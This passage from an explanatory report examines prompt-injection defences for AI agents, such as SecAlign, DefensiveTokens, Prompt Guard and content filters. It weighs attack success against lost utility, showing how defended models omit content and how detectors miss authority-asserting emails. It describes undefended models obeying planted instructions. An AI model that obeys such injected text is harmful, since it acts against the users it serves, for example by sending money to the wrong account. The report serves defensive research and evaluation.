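The rows don't add up to 100 percent, because a model can translate a question and also answer it, and some outputs fit no category. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens have almost identical attack success rates, but they differ in the 574 cases where the undefended model answered the question. With SecAlign, the model handled 54 percent of these correctly and omitted the question in 37 percent, compared with 27 percent and 60 percent with DefensiveTokens.

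Hermon and colleagues define fidelity as the share of outputs that don't ignore the planted text, and they conclude that every defence trades fidelity for security. Their definition exaggerates this trade-off. An output that only answers the planted question, such as "California", counts as faithful because it doesn't ignore the question. This inflates the scores of undefended models, which often obey planted text. SecAlign lowered fidelity from 92.3 to 73.9 percent, but the share of outputs that treated the question as data rose by 17 points. DefensiveTokens did clear damage on both measures.

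Stronger models also omitted content, which the attack success rate does not measure. In a version with 252 agent scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash never obeyed the planted text, so their attack success rate was zero, but their fidelity was only 53, 67 and 73 percent, respectively.

Further training can reverse some of the loss. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer correct handling to omission, and omission to obedience. On editing tasks, which they had left out of this training, omissions fell from 53.5 to 16.8 percent, and the model still obeyed the planted question less than 1 percent of the time.

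### What an average can hide

An average score may not show a loss of utility if only a few tasks depend on the missing content. Dhouib and colleagues also ran SecAlign++ on five ordinary tool-use benchmarks. Gemma's average score rose from 56.8 to 59.6, so a developer who looked only at these benchmarks would have concluded that the training did no harm. But the same training lowered Gemma's score by 16 points on AgentDyn, where the agent has to act on what tools return.

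Average success across tasks can rise even when filtering causes a serious loss on one of them. With the full firewall, Claude's success on Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's cases rose from 77 to 94 percent for summaries and from 88 to 95 percent for recommended responses, but fell by 41 points for indicator extraction. For an analyst whose workload is 45 percent summaries, 45 percent responses and 10 percent extraction, average success would rise from about 84 to 91 percent. The analyst might not notice the loss until a missing web address let an intruder back in.

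Tests on clean tasks can also miss a loss that appears during attacks. Prompt Guard 2 didn't reduce GPT-4o's benign utility on AgentDyn, but utility under attack fell from 56 to 21 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter discarding whole tool outputs. Attack success fell by only 11 points, so in this test the filter disrupted far more tasks than attacks.

False-alarm rates per observation also understate the loss in completed tasks, so Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool outputs.

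### Why filtering can help during an attack

Filtering raises utility under attack when it prevents more failures than it causes. ATrust and *Prismata* both raised it in the tests described earlier, with a small loss of utility on clean tasks. The net effect depends on how vulnerable the agent is without the filter.

Let *a* be the share of tasks that an unfiltered attack ruins, *m* the filter's miss rate, and *c* the share of otherwise successful tasks that its false alarms ruin. If the injection is in a document that the task doesn't need, the filter helps when:

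*c* < 1 − (1 − *a*) / (1 − *m* × *a*)

With the invoice assistant's original values, *a* = 0.40 and *m* = 0.10, the limit is 37.5 percent. The filter's false alarms ruin about 10 percent of errands, so it helps considerably. If attacks ruin only 5 percent of errands because the model is more robust, the limit falls to 4.5 percent, and the same filter ruins more errands than it saves. If the injection is in the same document as the amount due, deleting the document ruins the errand even when the filter correctly flags it.

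This comparison covers only attacked errands. The invoice filter reduced completion from 80 to 72 percent on clean errands and raised it from 48 to 69 percent on attacked ones. It would increase total completions only if attackers targeted more than about 27 percent of errands. In ordinary use, the reason to have such a filter is to prevent damage from attacks, such as money sent to the wrong account, rather than to complete more tasks.

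### What a perfect detector would still cost

Filtering loses some tasks to false alarms, and better detection removes that part of the loss. A detector that always identified planted text correctly would not delete the supplier's genuine reminder. With the same accuracy, Bhowmik's reranker would have dropped no memories, because nobody had planted any.

A filter that detects attacks correctly would still lose evidence if it deleted whole documents instead of only the attacks. Deleting only the attacks also does harm when the attacker's text is the evidence. Flagging a malicious web address in a security log is correct, but the address is also the answer to the analyst's question, so the system has to preserve it as data. It also has to preserve a sentence planted in a review that the user wants translated into Spanish.

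Filtering rejects fewer legitimate instructions only if the detector can take into account what the user asked for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two detectors on 8,400 professional emails in two versions, one with a clause asserting authority and the other with a neutral clause in its place. Neither version contained the usual attack phrases. At ranking the authority-asserting emails above the neutral ones, Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Even a detector that could tell the versions apart could not determine from that whether the user had authorised the action, since a request to share a file may be fine in one task and harmful in another.

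Better detection usually takes more time and tokens, because it requires a larger model, more context or repeated checks. It saves time only when the agent would otherwise have had to recover from a false alarm.

When the evidence remains ambiguous, whether to drop a sentence depends on the system's job. Hermon and colleagues apply the rule used earlier for setting a threshold. If wrongly dropping a sentence does nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping one, as it might for a translator, the system should drop a sentence only when the probability of an attack is above 90 percent. For an assistant that makes payments, the harms may be reversed, which would lower the threshold to 10 percent. An office assistant that translates contracts and pays invoices needs both thresholds.
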